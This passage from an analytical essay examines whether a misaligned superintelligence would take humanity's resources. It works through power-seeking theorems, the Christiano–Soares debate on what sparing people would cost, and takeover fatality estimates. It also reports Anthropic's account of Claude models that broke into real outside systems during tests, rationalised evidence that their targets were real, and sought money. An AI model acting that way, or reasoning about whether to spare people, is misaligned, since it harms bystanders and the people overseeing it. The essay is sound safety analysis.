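If people's region has a weight of zero, the agent burns all three bits there and uses the energy to turn its home region into 111, for a score of 3. Without people's region, it would have to burn one of its own bits to change another, and would score only 1.

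A positive weight changes what the agent does to people's region, but the agent still interferes.

| Weight on people's region | People's region at the end | Home region at the end | Score | Best score if people's region stays at 101 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | XXX | Three 1s | 3 | 1 |
| 0.25 | XXX | Three 1s | 3 | 1.5 |
| 0.75 | 1X1 | Two 1s, one X | 3.5 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 111 | One 1, two Xs | 7 | 5 |

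If the agent gives 1s in the people's region a weight of 0.25, it burns both of them, because it loses half a point there and gains one point from a third 1 at home. At a weight of 0.75, the same exchange would lose 1.5 points to gain one, so the agent keeps people's 1s and burns only their 0. At a weight of 2, it burns two of its own bits and uses half the energy to turn people's 0 into a 1. The region is now 111, which is better by the agent's standard, but the people there wanted 101.

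The 0 never survives because it is worth nothing to the agent as it is, and the agent can gain by burning or changing it. Benson-Tilsen and Soares prove that, for any positive weight, at most one 0 is left in people's region at the end.

Their claim that the agent will interfere with the region whatever its values are is slightly too strong. If people's region had started at 111 with a weight of 2, the agent would have had no reason to touch it. A region is safe if it is already in the state the agent likes best and is worth more to the agent in that state than as fuel. But the state people prefer is unlikely to be the best one for a goal that has nothing to do with them.

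### Whether taking is worthwhile

Burning a bit takes no effort in the Bit Universe. A real system would have to reach people's region, overcome any resistance and turn what it found into something useful. If those steps used 0.4 units of energy per bit, the agent would still gain 0.6. If they used 1.2 units, the agent would do better to leave the region alone.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares argue that this comparison settles the question even if far more energy is available elsewhere, since the agent could take that energy and the Earth's resources too. They doubt that stripping the Earth would use up more resources than it yielded, because people already extract a surplus from the biosphere with much less ability than such an agent would have.

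Richer regions elsewhere could still protect people if they supplied everything the agent could use. Suppose the six-bit example also has an uninhabited region of three bits, with a weight of zero. The agent can turn its home region into 111 by burning only the uninhabited one, so it has nothing to gain from people's bits. But if it had three more 0s at home, it would burn both regions. Tipler's argument therefore works for goals that an agent can finish with resources from elsewhere.

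A shortage of equipment could also protect people for a time. In the model, the agent acts in every region at every step, but a real system has a limited number of machines. If a machine gathered ten units of energy a day in space and three on people's land, each machine on people's land would gather seven fewer units a day than it could in space. The system would turn to people's land only once it had filled the better sites. How soon that happened would depend on how fast it could build machines and how many better sites there were.

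### What the model leaves out

The model has only one agent. Other agents, including people, appear only as part of how a region responds to the agent's actions. The model can therefore include resistance that the agent can predict, but it doesn't represent people bargaining, forming alliances or designing the agent.

The agent also knows what every action will do. Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge that no real system could know this, and that their model can't show when a limited system would start to behave like the agent. They claim only that a sufficiently powerful system would probably strip a region of its resources if it could work out how. A system unsure what it might need from people would have a reason to wait, which could protect them. But uncertainty could also make things worse if it led the system to gather extra resources in case its plans went wrong.

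Adding up the regions' values separately rules out goals that depend on how regions compare, such as wanting one planet to be unlike all the others. Treating regions as separate also leaves out the danger that, on the real Earth, a system could kill people without entering any place where they live, for example by releasing enough heat elsewhere to warm the whole planet.

Only the final state counts towards the score, so the agent has no objection to theft itself. It has no reason to hurry, because it can take any number of steps before halting. It also prefers a higher score no matter how high its score already is.

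### Agents that are content with little

A *satisficing* agent, the kind Simon proposed, needs only a good enough score. Suppose one in the six-bit example gives people's region no weight and accepts any score of at least 1. It can reach that score using only its home region, but it would equally accept a plan that uses up everything people have. If the threshold is 2, it needs at least one of people's bits. A satisficing agent can therefore leave people alone only if it can reach its threshold without their resources.

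Yudkowsky doubts that such an agent would stay content. He has argued that companies want AI systems that solve hard problems, so they train systems to keep trying when a more easygoing one would stop. He has also argued that being content would not stop an agent from changing, since it could accept becoming a maximizer as a good enough plan. He and Soares also expect an advanced system to want many different things. If even one of those wants had no limit, the system would have a use for any resources the others left over.

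The point about training is weaker than it looks, because persisting at a task is different from having unlimited wants. A locksmith may work all night on a difficult lock and still go home once it opens. Training on hard problems rewards effort until the problem is solved, but we can't infer from this that a system would then look for more to do.

An agent that has no objection to becoming a maximizer may still lack a reason to become one. The danger depends on how the agent searches for plans, and it may find simpler plans first. Designers could try to give the agent a goal that accounts for side effects, including those of anything it builds. Several researchers have worked on such limits, but according to Benson-Tilsen and Soares, nobody yet knows how to make them reliable.

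The argument about many wants is the hardest to answer. Even a very weak want, if it is unlimited, can determine how an agent uses resources that its other wants don't require. People would be protected only if that want were for their welfare, or if another want gave the agent a reason not to take what is theirs.

### From useful to pursued

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects that people conflate three claims about power. The first is that power would help with a wide range of goals. The second, which is stronger, is that a wide range of agents would probably pursue it. The third and strongest is that they would pursue it so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose control of its future. Money, for example, would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values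 fairness, the rule of law and other people's welfare.

Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, had already applied this kind of criticism to the regional model. He accepts that an agent that cares nothing for people would treat them badly, and compares this to how little he cares for the coffee beans he grinds every morning. But he objects that the model gives no reason to expect such an agent. The weight on people's region comes from outside the model, presumably from the designers, who could make it large. The agent would then move resources into people's region instead of out of it.

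This is a good objection to Benson-Tilsen and Soares's claim that powerful systems would behave this way by default. It does not affect their theorems, or the efficiency argument's step from indifference to taking people's resources, because both assume an agent that gives people no weight.

A large weight would not be enough either. In the six-bit example, the agent with a weight of 2 moved resources into people's region but still destroyed the pattern they wanted. Designers have to get right both what the agent values about the region and how much it values it. Benson-Tilsen and Soares think this is difficult because human preferences are complicated. Thorstad is right that their theorems don't support that claim, but Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's proof about incomplete goals gives it some support.

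Thorstad also suggests safeguards that designers could add. For each plan, the agent could estimate the probability γ that people would not judge the plan a moral catastrophe. It could then multiply the plan's score by γ or γ², or discard the plan if γ is too low.

Suppose leaving people alone scores 1 and has a γ of 1, while stripping their region has a γ of 0.1. If stripping scores 3, multiplying by γ reduces that to 0.3, and the agent leaves people alone. If stripping scores 200, multiplying by γ gives 20 and multiplying by γ² gives 2, so the agent strips the region either way. Discarding plans with a low γ is the better safeguard because it works no matter how much the agent would gain. But it relies on the agent to estimate γ honestly, when the agent would score more if its estimates were high.

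### Counting possible goals

Some of Thorstad's best-known objections concern a different set of theorems that Alexander Turner and colleagues published in 2021. Benson-Tilsen and Soares take an agent's goal as given and work out what it would do, whereas Turner and colleagues ask which actions would be best for most goals.

Suppose an agent can shut down, which leads to one final state, or stay on and choose among three others. If each of the four states is equally likely to be its favourite, staying on is best three times out of four. Turner and colleagues prove a general version in which the agent collects rewards from the states it passes through. Roughly, for most ways of rearranging the rewards among the states, the agent does at least as well by going where it has more options. They also conjecture, without proving it, that such agents would tend to accumulate resources at the expense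 of others.

Thorstad answers with a thought experiment in which designers replace the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states where the agent only counts sheep and can never leave. If Dreamland has nine states and staying on leads to three others, an agent whose favourite state is picked at random has a three in four chance of choosing Dreamland. If real agents would behave this way, designers have an easy way to make them harmless. But if real agents wouldn't, because they would see that all nine states are much the same, then counting states doesn't predict how they would respond to ordinary shutdown either.

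He makes a related point about an old lady crossing the street. He could help her, rob her, blackmail her or murder her, and most rearrangements of his values would favour one of the crimes. That doesn't make him likely to commit one, because his values weren't arranged at random. Likewise, an AI system's values depend on its training and on its capacity to learn what people care about.

These objections are convincing against predictions based on counting goals, but they don't apply to the regional model, whose proofs don't depend on such counts. They do weaken one defence of the efficiency argument, the claim that harmless outcomes are rare among all the things an AI system might want.

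### Agents with random goals

In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher Gallow works out what a superintelligence would probably do if its desires were drawn at random from all possible desires. Like Thorstad, he distinguishes what would be useful from what is worth pursuing. Being a billionaire might help Gallow, but he is unlikely to try to become one because he values the time it would take more than the money. An AI that wanted only to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible would be foolish to stop and gather resources on the way.

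Faced with two options, a random agent is equally likely to prefer either. When there are more than two, Gallow finds a bias towards options that leave less to chance. He measures this by

‖P‖ = √(p₁² + p₂² + p₃² + …)

where the p's are the probabilities of an option's possible outcomes. A certain outcome scores 1, an even chance of two outcomes scores 0.71, and an even chance of three scores 0.58. In his illustration with three options, the resulting probabilities are about 38%, 33% and 29%, not far from a third each.

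Gallow also finds biases towards keeping one's present desires and towards actions that allow more choices later. These biases partly conflict when applied to plans to gain power. Power opens up more choices, so more plans begin by gaining it, but each of those plans leaves more to chance. In a draft, Gallow wrote that he had no idea which effect would be stronger. He concludes that the biases give predictions of catastrophe weak support at best.

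His criticism does apply to the regional model, because he allows an agent to have desires about its own actions. A system that wants to calculate the digits of π might dislike interrupting the calculation to take people apart for their atoms. An agent scored only on the final state of each region can't have that preference, or a preference for delivering milk quickly.

But the biases Gallow finds are weak partly because he assumes that how much an agent likes one possible world is independent of how much it likes any other. An agent that loves a world with a million paperclips is then no more likely than any other agent to love a world with a million and one. It would be odd to say that such an agent wants paperclips. Resources are most useful for goals with a pattern, such as having more of something, and drawing desires under this assumption almost never produces such goals.

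In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) finds more truth in the idea that agents would seek power. He treats one position as more powerful than another if it lets an agent bring about a wider range of outcomes, or of probabilities of outcomes. A random agent is more likely to choose a position that offers everything another does and more, and is almost certain to choose it if its range is wider in every direction.

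Few real choices are like that, because most open up some possibilities and close off others. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. In one position, the agent can rule out any one outcome it chooses, leaving the other three equally likely. In another, it can raise the probability of any one outcome to 1/2, leaving 1/6 for each of the rest. An agent that hates one outcome and is happy with the others prefers the first position, because the second leaves a 1/6 chance of the outcome it hates. An agent that wants one outcome and cares about no other prefers the second, which gives it a 1/2 chance of that outcome instead of 1/3. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of positions by power can predict random agents' choices in every such case.

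The difficulty largely disappears when an agent could gain nearly absolute power, because the ability to bring about almost any outcome is useful for almost any goal. Tarsney therefore expects power-seeking to be easier to predict in an agent with a good chance of nearly absolute power than in one surrounded by strong rivals. The efficiency argument is about the first kind of agent, a superintelligence that people cannot stop. His result supports the argument where its premises hold, but has little bearing on the weaker systems that come earlier.

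Tarsney does not dispute the regional model's proofs, but he objects that they rely on particular rules about regions and resources, so they can give only limited support to a claim about a wide range of situations. He also points out that one agent's power need not reduce another's. If friends are ordering a pizza and each would go along with whatever anyone else suggested, each has complete power over the toppings. Land and sunlight are harder to share this way, since a field covered in solar panels has little light left for wheat.

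Tarsney's results also count against another of Thorstad's proposed fixes, capping how much the agent can value any outcome. Tarsney's agents already have such a cap, since they value every outcome between 0 and 1. An agent with a 99% chance of getting its favourite outcome could still gain from resources that raised the chance to 99.9%, unless it had to give up something it cared about to get them.

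### How today's systems treat bystanders

Thorstad thinks that language models' grasp of morality makes an indifferent superintelligence less likely. He asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to suppose it was a superintelligence whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and asked whether it would consider giving everyone tumours to speed up its research. It refused and gave the right moral reasons. This is good evidence that the model understood what was wrong with the plan, but weaker evidence of how a system would act while working on a task.

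In September 2026, Anthropic published *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, which covers four cases where its Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests. The models were instructed to attack a practice target in a setting described as a simulation without internet access, but the test set-up was connected to the real internet by mistake. The models were running without the safeguards against cyberattacks that Anthropic includes in its released products.

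Anthropic identified two faults, recklessness and biased reasoning. The models were willing to do harm in the narrow pursuit of a task, and they explained away evidence that the systems they were attacking were real. In the most serious case, the model also tried to get money to pay for something it needed for the task. This is a small real example of a system seeking resources as a means to an end, at the expense of people who had nothing to do with the exercise.

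However, the models behaved as if outsiders counted for something. One stopped once it realized that its target was real, although it usually carried on when Anthropic re-ran the case from earlier points. Another became much less likely to continue when Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorized the attack. The model in the most serious case stopped only when the evidence that it was on the real internet was unmistakable. A system can apparently give people some weight and still harm them if it persuades itself that nobody real is affected. The theorems don't cover this danger because the agent in them always knows what its actions will do.

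The incidents give little support to the idea that today's systems seek resources without limit. Anthropic found that the models never pursued anything beyond the exercise, did not try to hide what they had done, and in some cases tried to stop the task. A search of about 481 million transcripts found no other cases as serious. These findings fit the reply to Yudkowsky that persistence at a task need not turn into an unlimited want, but the incidents also show that persistence alone can harm bystanders.

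When Anthropic recreated the situation in a simulation, the model from the most serious case did something severely harmful in 82% of runs, compared with 31% and 33% for two newer models. The newer models did so only after correctly stating that the setting was simulated, so their rates are a poor guide to what they would do to real people. Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody is telling the model to carry out an attack.

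## What it would cost an AI system to spare humanity

The theorem on partial concern implies that an agent that cares a little about people is certain to take something from them only if the gain matters more to it than their fate does. How much an AI system would need to care about people to spare them therefore depends on how much it would give up by doing so. Nearly everyone who has estimated that amount thinks it is tiny, but they disagree about whether an AI system would have any reason to give it up.

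### Earth's share of the sunlight

The Sun shines equally in all directions. When its light has travelled the distance d to the Earth, it has spread over a sphere with an area of 4πd². The Earth, with radius R, blocks a disc with an area of πR², so its share of the light is

πR² / 4πd² = R² / 4d²

Earth has a radius of about 6.4 million metres and orbits about 150 billion metres from the Sun, so it intercepts about 4.5 parts in 10 billion of the Sun's light.

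An advanced AI system might build a Dyson swarm, a set of collectors around the Sun that captures most of its light. It would have to leave a gap to keep the Earth lit. Yudkowsky compares asking for that gap with asking the French businessman Bernard Arnault, whose wealth he gives as $170 billion, for $77. Arnault would say no, even though $77 is the same share of his wealth as the gap is of the Sun's light.

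Yudkowsky says the comparison refutes only the argument that superintelligences will leave people alone because the solar system is so large. He does not mean that Arnault has never done any good, or that the comparison proves an AI system won't care about people. Arnault could spend $77 on a biscuit if he wanted to, but his wealth doesn't make him want to. Even if he spent his money at random, he could afford only about 2.2 billion things at that price, out of far more that he could buy.

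An AI that did care could keep people alive for much less than the equivalent of $77. Yudkowsky points out that eight billion bodies running on 100 W each use 800 GW. That is about two parts in 10¹⁵ of the Sun's output, and the same share of Arnault's fortune is less than a twentieth of a cent. Growing the food that supplies this energy takes far more energy, but even 1,000 times as much would be equivalent to about 36 cents.

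### Waste heat before any swarm

The Earth's share of sunlight matters only if people are still alive when the AI builds its swarm. Industrial growth on the Earth could kill them much earlier by heating the planet. Balbi and Lingam (2024), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, estimate the warming as

ΔT = T₀ × [(1 + 4Q / (S × (1 − A)))^(1/4) − 1]

T₀ is the Earth's present average temperature, 288 K. Q is the waste heat per square metre of the planet's surface, now about 0.04 W. S is the sunlight reaching the top of the atmosphere, 1,360 W per square metre, and A is the share of it that the Earth reflects, about 0.3. The table applies the formula to three levels of warming.

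| Warming | Possible effect | Waste heat per square metre | Doublings from today's energy use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 °C | Worldwide collapse of biodiversity | 20 W | 9 |
| 12 °C | Large areas too hot for humans and most other mammals | 42 W | 10 |
| 42 °C | The planet may start to lose its water | 172 W | 12 |

If energy use grew by 1% a year, nine doublings would take more than six centuries. Binder's automated economy would double about once a year, so it could complete them in about nine years if its energy use grew as fast as its output. Capturing all of the Sun's light would take about 44 doublings, so the heat would reach the first of these levels some 35 doublings before the swarm was complete.

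The formula leaves out other changes to the climate, so Balbi and Lingam expect the real warming to be greater. Solar panels add less heat than fusion or fission. But by the same formula, covering the whole planet with panels that reflected no sunlight would still warm it by about 27 °C and leave nowhere to grow food.

An AI system could keep people alive by moving its industry into space before the Earth got too hot, or by letting the Earth heat up and housing people in cooled shelters. The main disadvantage of either option would probably be that the system grew slightly more slowly.

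### What a delay costs

Delay matters to an agent that wants as many resources as possible, because the universe is expanding and every year some galaxies pass beyond the reach of any spacecraft launched from Earth. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord estimates the loss at about one part in five billion a year. The region that people could still influence, which he calls the affectable universe in *The Edges of Our Universe* (2021), contains about 20 billion galaxies, so the loss is about four galaxies a year.

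| Delay | Share of the affectable universe lost | The same share of $170 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Two days | About 1 part in a trillion | 19 cents |
| One month | 17 parts in a trillion | $2.80 |
| One year | 200 parts in a trillion | $34 |
| Five years | 1 part in a billion | $170 |

For an AI that could reach other galaxies, almost all of the loss from sparing humanity would come from delay. Giving up the Sun's light would matter little, since the Sun is only one of at least 10²¹ stars in the affectable universe. A month's delay would lose at least 17 billion stars. That is a tiny share of the total, but an agent that gave people no weight would still prefer having those stars to sparing humanity.

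An impatient AI would also lose much more by sparing humanity. Suppose it valued everything 5% less for each year it had to wait. With a month's delay, it would lose about 0.4% of all it hoped to gain, which is more than 200 million times the share in the table.

### Christiano's reply to Soares

In 2023 Soares wrote an essay on why an AI that was indifferent to people would kill them. One reason he gave was that burning the biosphere for energy might let the AI launch its spacecraft sooner and reach galaxies that would otherwise have moved too far away. The biosphere holds about as much energy as the Earth gets from the Sun in 1.4 days. If burning it saved 1.4 days, the amount the AI could reach would increase by a little less than one part in a trillion.

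Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who helped develop the training of AI systems from human feedback, replied that Soares should have put numbers on his argument. Christiano guessed that killing people would gain an AI between one part in a billion and one part in a trillion. He thought keeping the Earth livable would delay an AI by closer to a month than a year, and he considered the biosphere's energy negligible by comparison. He also found it more plausible that rapid industrial growth would ruin the climate than that people would survive until a Dyson swarm blocked their sunlight.

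Christiano argued that because sparing humanity would sacrifice so little, even a very slight preference about people would determine what happened to them. Suppose killing everyone would gain an AI one part in a billion. An AI that valued their survival at two parts in a billion would spare them, while one that valued their deaths that much would kill them even if it had no use for their resources. The gain from killing people would determine the outcome only if the AI's preference either way was worth less than one part in a billion.

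He thought few minds would care so little. A trillionth of what humanity produces is about $100 a year, and people spend far more than that on protecting the environment, treating fictional characters well and respecting gods they don't believe in.

Soares answered that he had meant to discuss only an AI with no concern for people, and he added a note to the essay saying so. He agreed that the case for expecting everyone to die also needs a reason to think that AI systems won't care about people. He and Yudkowsky likewise treat the efficiency argument and the claim that AI is unlikely to care about people even slightly as central points in *Resources for Chapter 5*, an overview in the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

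Commenting on a later essay by Soares, *Cosmopolitan values don't come free*, Christiano gave an AI takeover about a 50% chance of killing billions of people and said that humanity should strongly avoid one. He thought three other causes of such deaths were more likely than an indifferent AI killing people incidentally for their resources.

He considered conflict between AI systems the most likely. A month's delay loses very little for AI systems as a group, but it could greatly weaken one of them against its rivals. Suppose two equal rivals double their resources every year, and one pauses for a month to protect people. Its share of their combined resources falls from 50% to about 48.6%. That loss is nearly a billion times greater than the loss of a few galaxies.

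Soares didn't expect long fights over resources, because he thought a single AI could quickly gain a decisive lead. If he is right, an AI would lose one of its best reasons to hurry, and even slight concern for people would be more likely to be enough for it to spare them.

Christiano's second cause was takeover by weak AI systems. These systems might threaten people to make them back down and then carry out the threats. The systems might also be unable to make sure that people were harmless without killing them. His third cause was that an AI might want something other than as many resources as possible. It might want to turn the Earth in particular into a data centre, be unwilling to wait, or dislike people.

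### Slight kindness

Christiano's main reason to expect some kindness from AI systems was that humans show it. By kindness he meant respecting the preferences of whatever weak creatures happen to exist, and he thought humanity would give well over a millionth of its resources to this. Because humans are the only minds of their kind that anyone has observed, he found it strange that Soares and Yudkowsky seemed about 90% sure that AI systems would give less than a trillionth of theirs.

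As Christiano describes Yudkowsky's view, human kindness arose from many accidents, such as the need to trade favours and the habit of using empathy to understand others, and AI systems would be very unlikely to repeat them. Christiano replied that if ten separate things made humans kinder, kindness looks less like a fluke, because other minds would probably have their own reasons to become kind. Developers train AI systems to imitate people and treat them kindly, which seems at least as good a start toward kindness as evolution gave humans.

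But human kindness is a mixed precedent. People spend far more on meat, milk and eggs than on the welfare of the animals that supply them, so an AI system that cared slightly about humans may still harm them to get something it wanted more. Competition could also favour AI systems that cared only about power. It would eliminate kindness slowly if being kind took a millionth of a system's resources, but much faster if rivals were heating the oceans and protecting people took a much larger share.

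Soares's answer was mostly about what the AI would care *about*. He and Yudkowsky develop it in *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?* (2025), another page of the supplement. They imagine an AI with millions or billions of preferences, including one for "free people getting what they want". If it devoted a billionth of the universe to that preference, the amount would be ample, since by Ord's figure a billionth would cover a five-year delay.

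Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that people would like the result if an AI cared slightly about preserving them, because its other preferences would affect how it did so. People who want to preserve nature might still get rid of mosquitoes that kill children, and an AI that wanted to preserve people might similarly alter them. It might grant every wish, including somebody's wish for humanity to be destroyed. It might hold people to the values of the 2020s forever, or count nearly all animals as people and build a paradise for nematodes, the most numerous of them. Yudkowsky and Soares offer these as examples of the many ways an AI could care slightly, not as predictions.

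Christiano had already answered a version of this in 2023. He argued that when people try to help a creature and find that it hates their help, they usually try something else, and that an AI could avoid killing people without having exactly the right philosophy. The exchange made Soares somewhat more inclined to expect that an AI would keep people alive and warp them instead of killing them. He accepted that preferences about existing creatures might be common enough to give that outcome at least a 1 in 1,000 chance.

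Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, a forum where much of this debate took place, thought that an AI's idea of kindness might change as it reflected. It might see no reason to favour existing beings over others it could create. Habryka suspected that he might come to think so himself, but Christiano doubted that most people would, however long they thought about it.

Christiano is more convincing on survival than on how well the survivors would live. Leaving people alone takes much less understanding of them than making them happy does, so a crude concern for them might be enough to keep them alive. An AI with that concern could still confine them or stop them from having children.

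### Specimens and scans

Scientific or historical interest might also lead an AI to give up the resources needed to spare humanity, though it could keep records instead of people. In *Won't AI find us fascinating or historically important?* (2025), Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that it might preserve human brains in amber or store a record of how people's atoms were arranged.

Keeping records of people would probably take far fewer resources than keeping them alive. In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (autumn 2025), Ryan Greenblatt estimated that preserving the Earth would probably take less than a billionth of an AI's resources. Keeping people only as uploads, which are working digital copies of their brains, might take about a trillionth. Storing the uploads without running them would take even less.

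*Epistle to the Successor*, an open letter to a future AI system, gives a better reason to keep the originals. An AI that expects to learn much more should keep its options open, and sparing the biosphere might take fewer resources than destroying it and later bringing it back. The letter adds that resurrected humans would be much less inclined to trust the AI.

The resources an AI would need to restore life depend on how good its records were. If sparing the biosphere delayed the AI by a month, the AI would lose at least 17 billion stars, and rebuilding the biosphere from perfect records would surely take fewer. Without good records, the AI might never recover what it had destroyed, however many stars it had. The letter's argument therefore gives an AI a strong reason to wait until it has recorded life on Earth thoroughly, but only a weak reason to spare that life afterwards.

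### Payment from distant or future parties

Soares thinks an AI with no interest in people might still scan human brains and store the scans, in case it later met aliens who wanted to buy them. The aliens might then run digital copies of people for their own purposes. In the supplement's page on fascination, he and Yudkowsky call this the most plausible story they know in which humanity goes on living. Yudkowsky and Soares do not consider it a happy ending, and the scanned people might all have died long before then.

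Christiano described a form of trade that could protect living people. A civilization that keeps control of its AI systems could later run simulations in which an AI wrongly believes it has defeated its makers, and reward any AI that treats those makers kindly. An AI that really had defeated its makers could not be sure that it wasn't in one of these simulations.

Let q be the probability that the AI gives to being in such a test, W the value of the reward, and c the cost of sparing people, with W and c both measured as shares of everything the AI hopes to gain. Roughly, it does better to spare people if

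q × W > c

If c, the share of its resources an AI system would give up to spare humanity, is one part in a billion, then a one in a million chance of a reward equal to 1% of those resources has an expected value of ten times c.

In an earlier essay on decision theory, Soares argued against hopes of this kind because somebody would still have to give the AI something it wanted. He doubted that many civilizations would care about humans in particular, when they could use the same resources to get AI systems to build giant gold obelisks or anything else. An AI could accept every offer worth more to it than the resources it gave up, so other offers would not automatically crowd out those made for humanity. But if hardly anyone was willing to make an offer for humans, q × W could be far below one part in a billion, and nobody has a good way to estimate it. Habryka added that the trade depends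 on some civilizations managing to control their AI systems, since otherwise nobody could offer the reward.

Christiano also mentioned a more abstract reason to cooperate. An AI might treat its own choice as evidence of what similar agents elsewhere would choose, and so be generous in the hope that they would be too. Soares said this reasoning had seemed like mumbo-jumbo to him whenever he tried to look at it closely.

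### People as a source of rivals

Soares also gave a reason for an AI to kill people that doesn't depend on the value of their resources. People who have built one superintelligence might build another, and the second could threaten the first. He thought taking people apart would probably be easier for the AI than protecting everything it owned from whatever they built next.

Shulman replied that guarding people would take few resources. He thought several superintelligent AI police per person would not use much energy compared with the person's own body, and could also help run the places where people lived. If each person had three guards that ran on 100 W each, guarding all of humanity would take 2.4 trillion watts, about one part in 70,000 of the sunlight that reaches the Earth. Christiano likewise thought even a moderately advanced AI civilization could use much less than a trillionth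 of its resources to make serious trouble from humans extremely unlikely.

This reply works well if the AI already has firm control of the world, because people could hardly build a superintelligence without chips, electricity and data centres, which guards could watch. During a takeover, the AI would have fewer machines to spare, and a mistake would be more dangerous to it. Soares's argument is therefore strongest for the weak systems that Christiano also worried about.

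Shulman also objected to how Soares presented the danger. He thought most people care much more about whether they and their families will die than about who controls distant galaxies, so predictions that everyone will die have to be accurate. Soares replied that he did not think his essay was misleading. He thought an AI was unlikely to merely confine people to the solar system with primitive technology, and said he counted most other ways humanity might continue as death.

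### Estimates since 2025

If misaligned AI systems take over, Greenblatt expects about half of all people to die and gives extinction about a 25% chance. He counts people as dead if an AI changes them beyond recognition or digitizes their brains against their will. He calls his notes low-effort and the subject very speculative.

He thinks there is about an 85% chance that the AI systems would have at least a small motive to keep people alive, whether from their own preferences or because somebody would pay them. But he gives a 20% chance that a small motive would not be enough. They might be impatient or locked in a race, or they might never get round to sparing people, since people and organizations are usually bad at doing things that matter very little to them, even when those things take few resources.

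Together, these figures imply a 68% chance that a small motive to spare people exists and is enough to protect them from industrial growth. After allowing for stronger motives, Greenblatt puts the chance that industrial growth kills a large share of humanity at about 25%, including a 15% chance that it kills everyone. Most of the remaining deaths in his estimate come from the takeover itself. A small motive would do little to prevent those deaths, because killing people might help the AI systems win or stay in power.

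A reader who commented on Redwood Research's page shared many of these intuitions but gave at most a 10 to 15% chance that an AI would care even a little. Replacing Greenblatt's 85% with 15% cuts the 68% to 12%. The reader's main reason was that people who could make an AI care about them in the right way would probably have prevented the takeover. This is a serious objection to the idea that training would make an AI care about people, but a weaker one to the idea that others would compensate the AI for sparing them. The reader assigned most of the 10 to 15% to this second possibility.

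One critic of Greenblatt's estimate thinks that AI systems would probably kill either very few people or nearly everyone. If people saw that the oceans were about to boil, they would fight back, and would either defeat the AI or give it a reason to exterminate them. The critic gives a 29% chance that people die out or that only a few survive, as if in a zoo, an 8% chance that an AI kills between 1% and 99% of people, and a 63% chance that it kills fewer than 1%. If only the first two outcomes count as takeovers, about 89% of people would die in a takeover on average.

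The critic also doubts that a rogue AI would calculate its losses in galaxies, since today's models often seem confused or malicious when they defy people. A confused or malicious AI might do something disastrous even if it stood to lose a great deal. People could fight back only if they saw the danger in time and still had the means to resist. If they did, an AI that spared them could lose much more than a month, because it would also risk losing the war.
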